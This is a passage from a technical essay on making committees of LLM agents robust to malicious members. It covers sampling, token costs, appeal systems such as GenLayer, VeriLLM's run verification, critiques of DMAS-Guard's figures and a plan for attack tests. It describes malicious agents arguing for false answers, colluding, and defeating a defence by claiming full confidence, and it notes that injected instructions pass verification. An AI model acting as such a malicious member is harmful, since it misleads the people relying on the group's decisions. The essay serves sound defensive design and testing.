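The attacker in the second run has to know in advance which agents will write to P, and choosing them at random prevents this. If P asks ten of the other 49 agents at random, and 16 of them are faulty, the chance that all ten are faulty is about one in a million. The protocol sends fewer messages but has a small chance of failure.

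*Towards Secure and Scalable Computation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (King, Saia and colleagues, 2006) uses random choices in this way. With fewer than a third of the processors faulty, each honest processor sends and processes a number of bits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. But some honest processors may miss the decision. With high probability, the share left out is at most a constant times 1/ln n, and 1/ln n falls slowly, from 26% for 50 processors to 7% for a million. *Breaking the O(n²) Bit Barrier*, a later paper by King and Saia, reaches full agreement with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary, and each processor sends roughly √n bits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

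These protocols are relevant here more for their principle than for direct use. In *An Empirical Study of a Scalable Byzantine Agreement Algorithm*, King, Oluwasanmi and Saia call one of the theoretical results impractical because the formulas hide large constants. They designed a more practical algorithm and discuss it for networks of more than about 1,000 processors.

An agent committee has the same problem when it announces its decision. A hostile proposer can collect the signed votes and show them to only some of the agents. The signatures prove the outcome to those agents, but the others don't know what they have missed. They can each ask ten random agents for the outcome, or read it from a shared board.

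### Counting the text that models read

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose each of 50 agents has written a 1,000-token answer to a question whose instructions and evidence take up 2,000 tokens. The group can check the answers in two ways:

- Everyone reads everything. Each agent reads the 2,000 tokens of context and the 49 other answers, which is 51,000 tokens. For 50 agents, that comes to 2.55 million.
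- Four reviewers read each answer. This takes 200 reviews, each with 2,000 tokens of context and 1,000 of answer, for a total of 600,000 tokens.

The reviewers receive about 12 times fewer answers, but the group reads only 4.25 times fewer tokens. The token reduction is smaller because each agent reads the context once in the first method and four times on average in the second. Two thirds of what the reviewers read is context.

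The saving disappears as committees grow. The 13-member committee that cut the risk of capture to 0.08% would read 1.95 million tokens for the 50 answers, and with 17 reviewers per answer the group's total returns to 2.55 million. If the group has only one proposal to check, the saving is about 12-fold, because 4 agents rather than 49 each read 3,000 tokens.

An agent could judge its four answers in one call and read the context only once, which would halve the total to 300,000 tokens. But then all four answers would have to be ready before the call, and an instruction hidden in one could affect the verdicts on the other three.

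Prices vary by model and change often, so this example assumes round figures of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reading everything costs $5.10, and using four reviewers per answer costs $1.20. These figures exclude what the reviewers write. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens in every call, the 50 calls for reading everything add $0.50 and the 200 reviews add $2.00. The totals become $5.60 and $3.20, so reading everything costs 1.75 times as much as using four reviewers, down from 4.25 times.

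Some providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the reading would cost as much as about 307,000 full-price tokens when every agent reads everything and about 107,000 with four reviewers, or about a third as much. The discount applies only when the agents use the same model from the same provider, so a committee with a mix of models loses much of it.

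A group can also use fewer tokens by having fewer agents write answers. *An Efficient Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocol Using Committee* (Sony, 2026), a preprint on classical agreement, describes a protocol in which only a random subset of participants broadcast proposals. According to its analysis, this reduces messages and computation but makes the protocol slow. If five agents wrote answers and four reviewed each one, the 50 agents in the example would read only 60,000 tokens in review.

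### What judging a fixed text saves

*DMAS-Guard* claims a much larger saving from having members judge an answer instead of writing one. A model needs one pass for each token it writes. If every pass reprocessed the whole text, writing an answer of L tokens after N tokens of context would take on the order of L × (N + L) units of work. Judging a finished answer takes one pass over N + L tokens. The manuscript concludes that judging takes about 1/L as much work as writing, which would be 1/1,000 in the example.

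Real systems store the intermediate results for text they have already read in a key-value cache, so each new token adds only its own processing. With 2,000 tokens of context and a 1,000-token answer, writing the answer and judging it each process about 3,000 tokens, so the total computation is about the same.

Judging an answer takes less time than writing one. Writing takes about 1,000 sequential steps, while judging takes one step in which the processor handles all the tokens together. *VeriLLM*, the system for checking that strangers' computers run a model correctly, uses the same difference. Its verifiers have the finished answer, so they run the model over the question and answer in a single pass. In a test with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, producing the answer took 1,278 milliseconds and checking it took 33, which is about 39 times faster. The verifiers worked in parallel,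 so the total computation fell by less than that.

*VeriLLM* reports its overhead as about 1% of the cost of inference, as 0.78% of inference time and, in the breakdown of that test, as 3.5% of total time once the blockchain steps are included. It also estimates the cost of checking as the prompt's length divided by the combined length of prompt and answer. For the same test, this gives 80%, far above the other figures.

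A committee gets the full time saving only if its members vote without reasoning first, which may make their judgments worse. A member that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it votes takes about as long as one that writes an answer.

### The 48% figure

*DMAS-Guard* claims in its abstract and conclusion to cut inference latency, the time until the answer is ready, by about 48% compared with BlockAgents, an earlier system in which agents debate and vote through a blockchain. That figure applies only to the time each system adds to an undefended group. In groups of six agents with no attacker, the manuscript reports that BlockAgents added 67.8% to the running time and DMAS-Guard added 35.4%, which is 47.8% less. Total time falls by 19%, from 167.8% of the undefended time to 135.4%.

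The percentages also don't match the manuscript's bar chart of running times. The table gives the average of the bar labels over the five network shapes.

| Attackers | No defence | BlockAgents | DMAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 s | 40.9 s (+56%) | 32.5 s (+24%) |
| 1 | 25.9 s | 42.7 s (+65%) | 33.6 s (+29%) |
| 2 | 28.0 s | 46.6 s (+66%) | 34.1 s (+22%) |

With attackers, the increases reported in the text are 72.3% and 37.1%, again higher than in the labels. According to the labels, the added time without an attacker falls by 57% and the total time by about 20%. The total saving is therefore about a fifth in both versions, but the mismatch is another reason to give the manuscript's measurements little weight. The test also provides little evidence about sampling, because a committee of four, the size in the manuscript's main experiments, would be most of a group of six.

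### Saving time by not waiting for everyone

The Aegean protocol saves time by ending the discussion once enough agents have agreed for long enough and cancelling the calls still running. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a debate in which all the agents had to finish each round. The table gives times for three commercial models.

| Problems | Time, waiting for all | Time, Aegean | Output tokens, waiting for all | Output tokens, Aegean |
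|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 49.2 s | 8.0 s | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| General knowledge | 57.2 s | 13.8 s | 10,700 | 3,300 |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 72.5 s | 26.4 s | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 543.6 s | 198.8 s | 73,800 | 64,800 |

Ruan and colleagues report that Aegean cut average time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and output tokens by a factor of 1.1 to 4.4, with accuracy at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The 20-fold saving comes from an overloaded system, where problems from the invitational examination arrived at one per second on eight graphics processors. A debate of up to six rounds took 6,571 seconds on average, and Aegean took about 325. Compared with a debate of up to four rounds, Aegean was 2.9 times faster. The token counts leave out input, although the agents reread each other's answers in every round.

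Adding agents increases the cost much more than the running time, because the agents work in parallel. When Ruan and colleagues went from three to seven copies of one model, the time per problem rose by 23% to 33%, while the number of calls per round more than doubled.

### Starting small and escalating

To save messages and tokens, a group can start each decision with a small committee and call a larger one only when something looks wrong. Gelles and Komargodski (2023), in *Brief Announcement*, take a similar approach to classical agreement by combining a protocol that uses little communication with one that uses more. If all n participants behave honestly, each sends a number of bits that grows only as a power of log n. If the first protocol detects a deviation, all honest participants agree that it has failed and run the second, sending roughly √n bits each. An attacker can make honest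 participants send more bits but can't change the result.

In their setting, a breach of the protocol triggers the larger committee. Epistemic faults don't breach the protocol, so a committee of agents needs a different trigger.

GenLayer, the blockchain whose programs can call language models, relies on appeals. A transaction passes through seven stages, according to GenLayer's documentation of June 2026:

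1. Pending: the transaction waits in a queue.
2. Proposing: one validator, the leader, runs the program and proposes a result.
3. Committing: the other validators run the program themselves and submit encrypted votes.
4. Leader revealing: the leader publishes its data and the decryption keys.
5. Revealing: the validators reveal their votes.
6. Accepted: a majority agrees, and a period for appeals begins.
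7. Finalized: the period ends without an appeal, or the last appeal is over, and the result becomes permanent.

The first round has five validators by default, though a project can choose a different number, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*. To appeal, someone must post a bond during the appeal period. New validators then join and decide whether to reopen the case, as GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains. If they do, a new leader produces a new result and the validators vote on it. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator in the network has taken part. A press report, *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, gives the first two sizes as five and 11, from a network of about 1,000.

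If 20% of a large pool is faulty, a committee that decides by majority is captured with these probabilities. The third row assumes that the set again doubles and stays odd.

| Members | Majority | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 23 | 12 | 0.06% |

If one decision in 20 goes to appeal, the group uses an average of 5.55 votes per decision, about half as many as if it always asked 11 members.

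GenLayer's sources are inconsistent about whether the first validators vote again. In *Appeals Process*, the original and new validators review the new result together, and in GenLayer's May 2025 article, "all validators, past and present" vote on it. But GenLayer's description of the seven stages specifies a fresh, larger set of validators.

Suppose faulty members captured the first committee of five, and the appeal goes to 11 members. If all 11 are new, faulty members win again in 1.2% of cases. If the original five stay and six join them, at least three of the 11 are already faulty, and the figure rises to 13%. (Both figures leave out the preliminary vote on whether to reopen the case.) An appeal should therefore go to members who did not vote before.

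New members may still repeat the first committee's mistake. GenLayer's new validators begin by reviewing the existing result, so they may copy the first majority's decision.

### Checking the run and not the answer

*VeriLLM* also sends disputes to a larger committee, but its committees answer a narrower question, which is whether a computer really ran the model it was paid to run. A provider might save money by using a smaller or compressed model, or by stopping early. A check works as follows:

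1. The provider runs the model and publishes hashes of the intermediate values it computed.
2. A few verifiers, drawn with a verifiable random function, run the same model over the question and the answer and compare their values with the provider's. They allow for small rounding differences between types of processor.
3. Each verifier commits to its verdict and its own values. It then has to reveal a random sample of the values, which it could hardly do if it had skipped the work.
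4. The majority decides. If it rejects the result, the provider can ask once for a larger committee.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the chosen tolerances caught 99.85% of the simulated attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. Blockchain fees were about a third of a cent per check.

A model that runs faithfully can still give a wrong answer, and *VeriLLM* would accept it. It would also accept the output of a model that obeyed an injected instruction, because the instruction is part of the model's input. In a committee of agents, this kind of check could help establish which model a member runs, for example when code assigns seats by model family. But the verifiers need their own copy of the model, so they can't check one that is available only through a commercial interface.

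A bound like the one for ordinary committees gives the size of the larger committee. If 80% of verifiers are honest, 39 members are enough to get the right result 99.9% of the time.

*VeriLLM* also sets payments so that only honest providers gain by disputing. In its example, a rejected provider that accepts the verdict loses 2 units. One that disputes ends up with a gain of 6 if it wins and a loss of 10 if it loses. If p is the chance of winning, disputing pays when

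6p − 10(1 − p) > −2,

which means p > 1/2. With enough honest verifiers, an honest provider wins more than half the time and a dishonest one less than half.

This rule corrects wrongful rejections, but when a captured committee accepts a false result, the provider has no reason to complain. An appendix also allows any verifier to dispute a result, but the example payments omit what a verifier would pay or earn by doing so. The penalties are also small compared with what an attacker might gain elsewhere. Losing 2 units when caught may deter a provider from cheating to save electricity, but not from getting a large fraudulent payment approved.

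### Who notices the error and who pays

An appeal system can correct only the wrong results that people or agents notice and appeal. Suppose again that 5.8% of first committees are captured and that appeals go to 11 new members. If nine out of ten wrong results are appealed, about 0.6% of harmful proposals still pass. If only half are appealed, 2.9% pass, and making the appeal committee larger barely helps.

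Anyone can appeal on GenLayer, so in principle anyone can watch. Appellants receive a reward if they are right and may lose their bond if they are wrong. The appeal may not go ahead without enough money to pay the new validators. The original user can include this money as a tip when submitting the transaction, or the appellant or a third party can supply it. According to GenLayer's *Finality*, developers can set a minimum amount for important transactions.

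Attackers can appeal too, so the bond has to be large enough to discourage them. If the first committee refuses a fraudulent payment of $1 million, the attacker has a 1.2% chance of winning an appeal to 11 new members. The appeal is unprofitable on average only if losing it costs more than about $12,000. A bond of that size would deter an honest user with a claim of a few hundred dollars, so the bond should depend on the amount at stake.

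Appeals help only while the decision can still be undone. If an agent deletes a backup as soon as five members approve, a successful appeal an hour later can't restore it. The system should hold such actions until the appeal period ends, or start with a large committee. In GenLayer, a user can skip the wait by paying for all validators to vote at once. Even then, a successful appeal against an earlier transaction can force the network to recompute the user's transaction.

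GenLayer says that its transactions resolve in under an hour and typically cost less than a dollar, while disputes on UMA, where people settle them, can take up to 98 hours. It gives no measurements to support these claims.

A group of agents can also use code to escalate disputes based on the votes, without waiting for a complaint. When five members are drawn from a pool that is 20% faulty, 88% of committees with a faulty majority contain exactly three faulty members, so the two honest members' dissent shows in the vote. Code could accept only results of 5–0 or 4–1 and send every 3–2 split to 11 new members. If the honest members vote alike and the faulty ones always oppose them, about a quarter of decisions are escalated. A harmful proposal then passes about 1% of the time, slightly less often than with 11 members from the start, and the average decision takes 7.8 votes. Nobody has to notice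 an error or post a bond, but whoever runs the group pays for the extra votes, and faulty members can trigger them at will.

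## Testing the committee under attack

Most of the risks calculated so far depend on assumed error rates for the members. A designer has to measure those rates by giving the committee proposals whose correct outcome is known while some agents attack it. *DMAS-Guard* describes such a test. Its numbers deserve little weight, as explained earlier, but its design shows what a committee test can and cannot measure.

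### The main experiment

Eight agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 800 randomly chosen questions from each of three sets: CSQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The agents were connected in five network shapes: chain, cycle, tree, star and complete. Committees of four needed three approvals. One of the eight agents was malicious, and it argued for false answers, tried to divert the others from their tasks, or pushed prejudiced views. Combining the question sets, network shapes and attacks gave 45 settings.

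The table shows accuracy in the chain network when the malicious agent argued for false answers.

| Questions | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 90.74% | 66.34% | 87.69% | 3.05 points |
| GSM8K | 80.10% | 51.67% | 72.71% | 7.39 points |
| MMLU | 90.04% | 68.37% | 86.44% | 3.60 points |

The manuscript claims that accuracy typically stays within 3 to 5 points of its level without an attack. The loss never exceeded five points on CSQA and MMLU, but on GSM8K it exceeded five points in 11 of the 15 settings and reached 8.58 points in the tree network. *SolidWall* reports lower GSM8K figures, which raise the count to 12 of 15. A wrong step in a calculation may be harder to notice than a wrong commonsense answer, but neither manuscript examines why the loss is larger on GSM8K.

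A second claim, "over 80% recovery" in all 45 settings, leaves "recovery" undefined. If it means the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores, only 17 settings reach 80%, none of them on GSM8K. If it means accuracy as a share of the level without an attack, all 45 settings exceed 80%, but so do some undefended networks, including all five on CSQA when the malicious agent tried to divert the others.

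The figures are also oddly precise. An accuracy of 90.74% in one run of 800 questions would mean 725.92 correct answers, so the figures must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of questions. The manuscript doesn't give the number of runs or any margins of error. For a single run of 800 questions, an accuracy near 88% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way.

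On CSQA, a defence that used a single central judge scored 5.2 points lower than the committee on average, which is probably a real difference. BlockAgents, another defence, scored higher than the committee in all five networks, but only by 1.1 points on average.

### What one malicious agent among eight can test

One malicious agent can't capture a committee of four, so the experiment tested only whether honest members can be fooled. A false answer needed at least two honest votes if the malicious agent could vote on its own answer, and three if it could not. The manuscript does not specify which rule applied.

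Adding malicious agents to a group of eight would not have allowed a test of capture within the one-third limit. Two malicious agents can't capture a committee of four, although they block it whenever the lottery draws both, which happens in 21% of draws. Three capture it in 7% of draws, but three of eight exceeds the limit, so the test needs a larger group.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose a committee of four needs three approvals, and each honest member independently rejects a good answer 10% of the time. If all four are honest, the committee fails to approve a good answer 5% of the time. If one member is malicious and always refuses, all three honest members have to approve, and the failure rate rises to 27%. The malicious member cannot block an answer alone, but it leaves no room for an honest mistake. *DMAS-Guard* does not count wrong rejections or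 timeouts, or explain how it scored questions that ended without a decision.

Wang and colleagues measured how often MAS-Shield wrongly rejected answers when there was no attacker. Three small models first judged each answer and flagged it unless all three approved. They flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of harmless answers. A panel of larger models then voted on the flagged answers, after which 1.9% to 3.1% of harmless answers were still rejected. A designer who looked only at accuracy under attack would miss these wrong rejections.

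### Larger groups

*DMAS-Guard* also tested different numbers of agents and proportions of malicious agents on CSQA. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five networks, with the defence always on.

| Agents | None malicious | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 89.2% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 77.8% |

In the complete network of ten agents, accuracy fell from 88.62% with no malicious agents to 78.57% with three, a large loss that the averages don't show. Increasing the network from 10 to 50 agents also reduced accuracy more (by 7.9 points) than making 30% of the 50 agents malicious (5.5 points). The manuscript calls the system scalable without discussing the accuracy lost by adding agents.

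This experiment could have tested capture, but the manuscript gives neither the committee size nor the threshold. If the committees again had four members and needed three approvals, malicious agents making up 30% of the group would capture 3.3% of committees in a group of 10, 6.1% in a group of 20 and 7.5% in a group of 50. Even at 7.5%, if malicious agents wrote 30% of the answers, capture would affect only about 2% of all answers. That is less than the margin of error for 800 questions, which is nearly three points at 78% accuracy.

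There are also no results for undefended groups of these sizes, so nobody can tell how much of the accuracy the defence preserved.

### Larger committees

*DMAS-Guard* reports that larger committees resist subtly wrong answers better. It tested committees of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 members, which needed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 approvals, and shows the results only as a chart. Larger committees are not always harder to fool, even if their members err independently. The table shows how often a false answer passes, depending on how often one member would approve it.

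| One member approves the false answer | 4 members, 3 approvals | 13 members, 9 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% of the time | 47.5% | 35.3% |
| 80% of the time | 81.9% | 90.1% |

Adding members makes the result worse once each member's probability of approving the false answer exceeds the threshold share τ/m. This could easily have happened in *DMAS-Guard*, where the model gave the subtly wrong answers a probability above 0.6 of being valid. The manuscript does not give the cut-off ρ. Every member would have approved these answers if ρ was 0.6 or lower, but most might have refused if it was 0.9.

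The same calculation can reveal shared mistakes. A designer measures how often a single member approves false answers, then calculates how often a committee of independent members would do so. If a single member approves 30% of false answers and a committee of 13 approves 10% instead of the 0.4% expected from independent members, its members are making the same mistakes.

### The missing collusion results

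*DMAS-Guard* lists four kinds of attack, including collusion between malicious proposers and malicious reviewers. Its tables cover only the other three, and its text and charts give no result for collusion. *SolidWall* also names this attack but reports no result for it. The main experiment had only one malicious agent, so collusion was not possible.

Wang and colleagues print a table for collusion, but its 15 figures for MAS-Shield, the undefended group and the group without an attack are identical to those in their table for mixed attacks on CSQA. Perhaps the mixed attacks included collusion, or perhaps the figures come from a different experiment. Only the figures for other defences are new. Accuracy averaged 53% with a single judge, compared with 67% for an undefended group under attack. A judge that sides with the attacker can plausibly do more harm than having no judge, but the repeated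 figures make the size of the effect doubtful.

The collusion test may also have been mild. Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the reviewers are malicious, which allows only one of the six in their main experiment. The first round needs unanimous approval from three reviewers, so one colluding reviewer could not pass a false answer unless honest reviewers also approved it.

### A test plan

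A more informative test would build the difficult cases deliberately:

1. Set the malicious share at the design limit, then go beyond it. A group of 50 that claims to tolerate faults in fewer than a third of its agents needs a test with 16 malicious ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which studies groups of models that include malicious ones, covers cases with fewer than half malicious, with half malicious and with collusion. Results beyond the limit show whether the committee fails gradually or all at once.
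2. Choose the committee's members instead of waiting for the lottery. In a group of 50 with 15 faulty agents, a committee of 13 that needs nine approvals is captured about once in 1,250 draws, so an ordinary test may never include a captured one.
3. Let the attackers know the rules. They should be able to collude, to use every attempt the system allows and to aim at the defence's weakest point. CP-WBFT scored well until Lee and colleagues added an attacker that claimed full confidence.
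4. Record wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and missing decisions separately. They call for different remedies, and Berdoz and colleagues could see that their agents mostly stalled only because they had counted stalled runs and corrupted decisions separately. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* likewise reports the share of safe answers and the delay separately. It points out that a system can avoid unsafe answers by abstaining, but that it also has to do useful work.
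5. Include a shared mistake. Give every member the same outdated or misleading document, then repeat the test with independent sources. The difference measures how much the committee depends on its evidence.

Choosing the members makes it possible to combine measurements with exact arithmetic. Take the committee of four that needs three approvals, drawn from 50 agents of which 15 are faulty. The designer runs 300 harmful proposals past committees with no faulty member, 300 past committees with one and 300 past committees with two. Suppose 0, 6 and 57 of them pass. Weighting these rates, and the 100% for captured committees, by the draw probabilities calculated earlier gives the overall chance that a harmful proposal passes:

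0.227 × 0% + 0.426 × 2% + 0.271 × 19% + 0.075 × 100% = 13.5%.

Three faulty votes out of four are already known to pass a proposal, so forced captures are useful for testing what happens next. They can show whether an appeal reaches new members, whether a check in code stops the action and whether the permission system refuses it. Forced blocks similarly test the timeouts, the limit on attempts and the handover to another committee or a person.

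### How many runs are enough

The limit of 0.6% for 500 tests without a failure, mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The formula also works for other confidence levels, and at 99% the limit is about 4.6/N.

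| Runs without a failure | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

In the example with 300 runs per kind of committee, the committees without a faulty member passed no harmful proposals. Their true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would add about 0.2 points to the 13.5%. If one of the 300 proposals had passed, the upper limit on that rate would be about 4.7/300, or 1.6%.

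The cost of testing rises in proportion to the precision required. At the prices assumed earlier ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), a decision by four members costs 6.4 cents if each member reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Bounding a failure rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 runs and costs about $190, while bounding it at one in a million takes three million runs and costs about $190,000. It therefore makes sense to calculate the risk of a rare draw and spend the test budget on the members' behaviour.

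The formula applies only to independent runs. Three thousand rewordings of 30 harmful proposals provide much less evidence than 3,000 different proposals, because a member that detects the harm in one version will probably detect it in the others. The tests also have to reveal any failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting its report that there was none. For a committee, this means using proposals whose correct outcome is certain and checking the action taken, since the recorded vote may look normal even if the action was wrong.

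The limit also does not cover attacks that the designer did not try. In *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical guarantee for agents that have to reach consensus in safety-critical fields such as aerospace, and test their method in simulations. Randomised smoothing generally runs a system on many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the most common output and calculates how large a change to the input would be needed to alter that output. The guarantee covers every change up to that size, including ones nobody has thought of. It complements attack tests but does not replace them, because an attacker may make a larger change and a stable answer can still be wrong.

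The results also apply only to the models that took part. In an open group, an operator could pass the test with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. To detect such switches, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but verify*, asked each of three open models 20 factual questions 25 times and compared embeddings of the answers. The average embeddings of two models were 0.16 to 0.31 apart, which they describe as 32 to 65 times the variation within a model. This overstates the difference, because they sum the distance over all 1,536 dimensions of the embedding but average the variation per dimension. On the same scale, the variation within the least consistent model is about 0.24. One answer may therefore not identify a model, although an average over 25 answers might.

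### Comparing the committee with one strong model

*DMAS-Guard* compares its committee with a central judge and with BlockAgents, but not with one agent that answers the questions alone. A committee uses several times as many tokens as one model, and the extra computation could explain a better result.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with several kinds of agent group, each given the same total budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows accuracy at two of the budgets, averaged over four models and two question sets.

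| Reasoning tokens | One agent | Two agents debate | Several agents answer, a judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |

The single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, except at 100 tokens, where the models produced hardly any useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Agents write their messages from context that a single agent could read in full, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. A group may still do better when the context is so long or cluttered that one model uses it badly.

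Systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini models' visible reasoning in a single call stopped well short of the requested budget, while groups produced more of it because they made several calls. A test should therefore count the tokens actually used, including each committee member's input, which Tran and Kiela leave out. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, four members that each read 3,000 tokens and write 1,000 cost as much as one model at the same prices that reads 3,000 and writes 5,800. A stronger model with higher prices would get fewer tokens for the same money.

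Tran and Kiela's agents were all honest, so their result concerns accuracy, not protection against attack. The comparison has to cover both. A single judge drawn at random from the 50 agents has a 30% chance of being faulty and passes a harmful proposal at least that often, compared with 13.5% for the committee of four in the worked example. If a trusted operator runs the judge, that 30% risk disappears, but the judge can still make mistakes or obey an injected instruction. Testing it on the same harmful proposals can measure how often it does.
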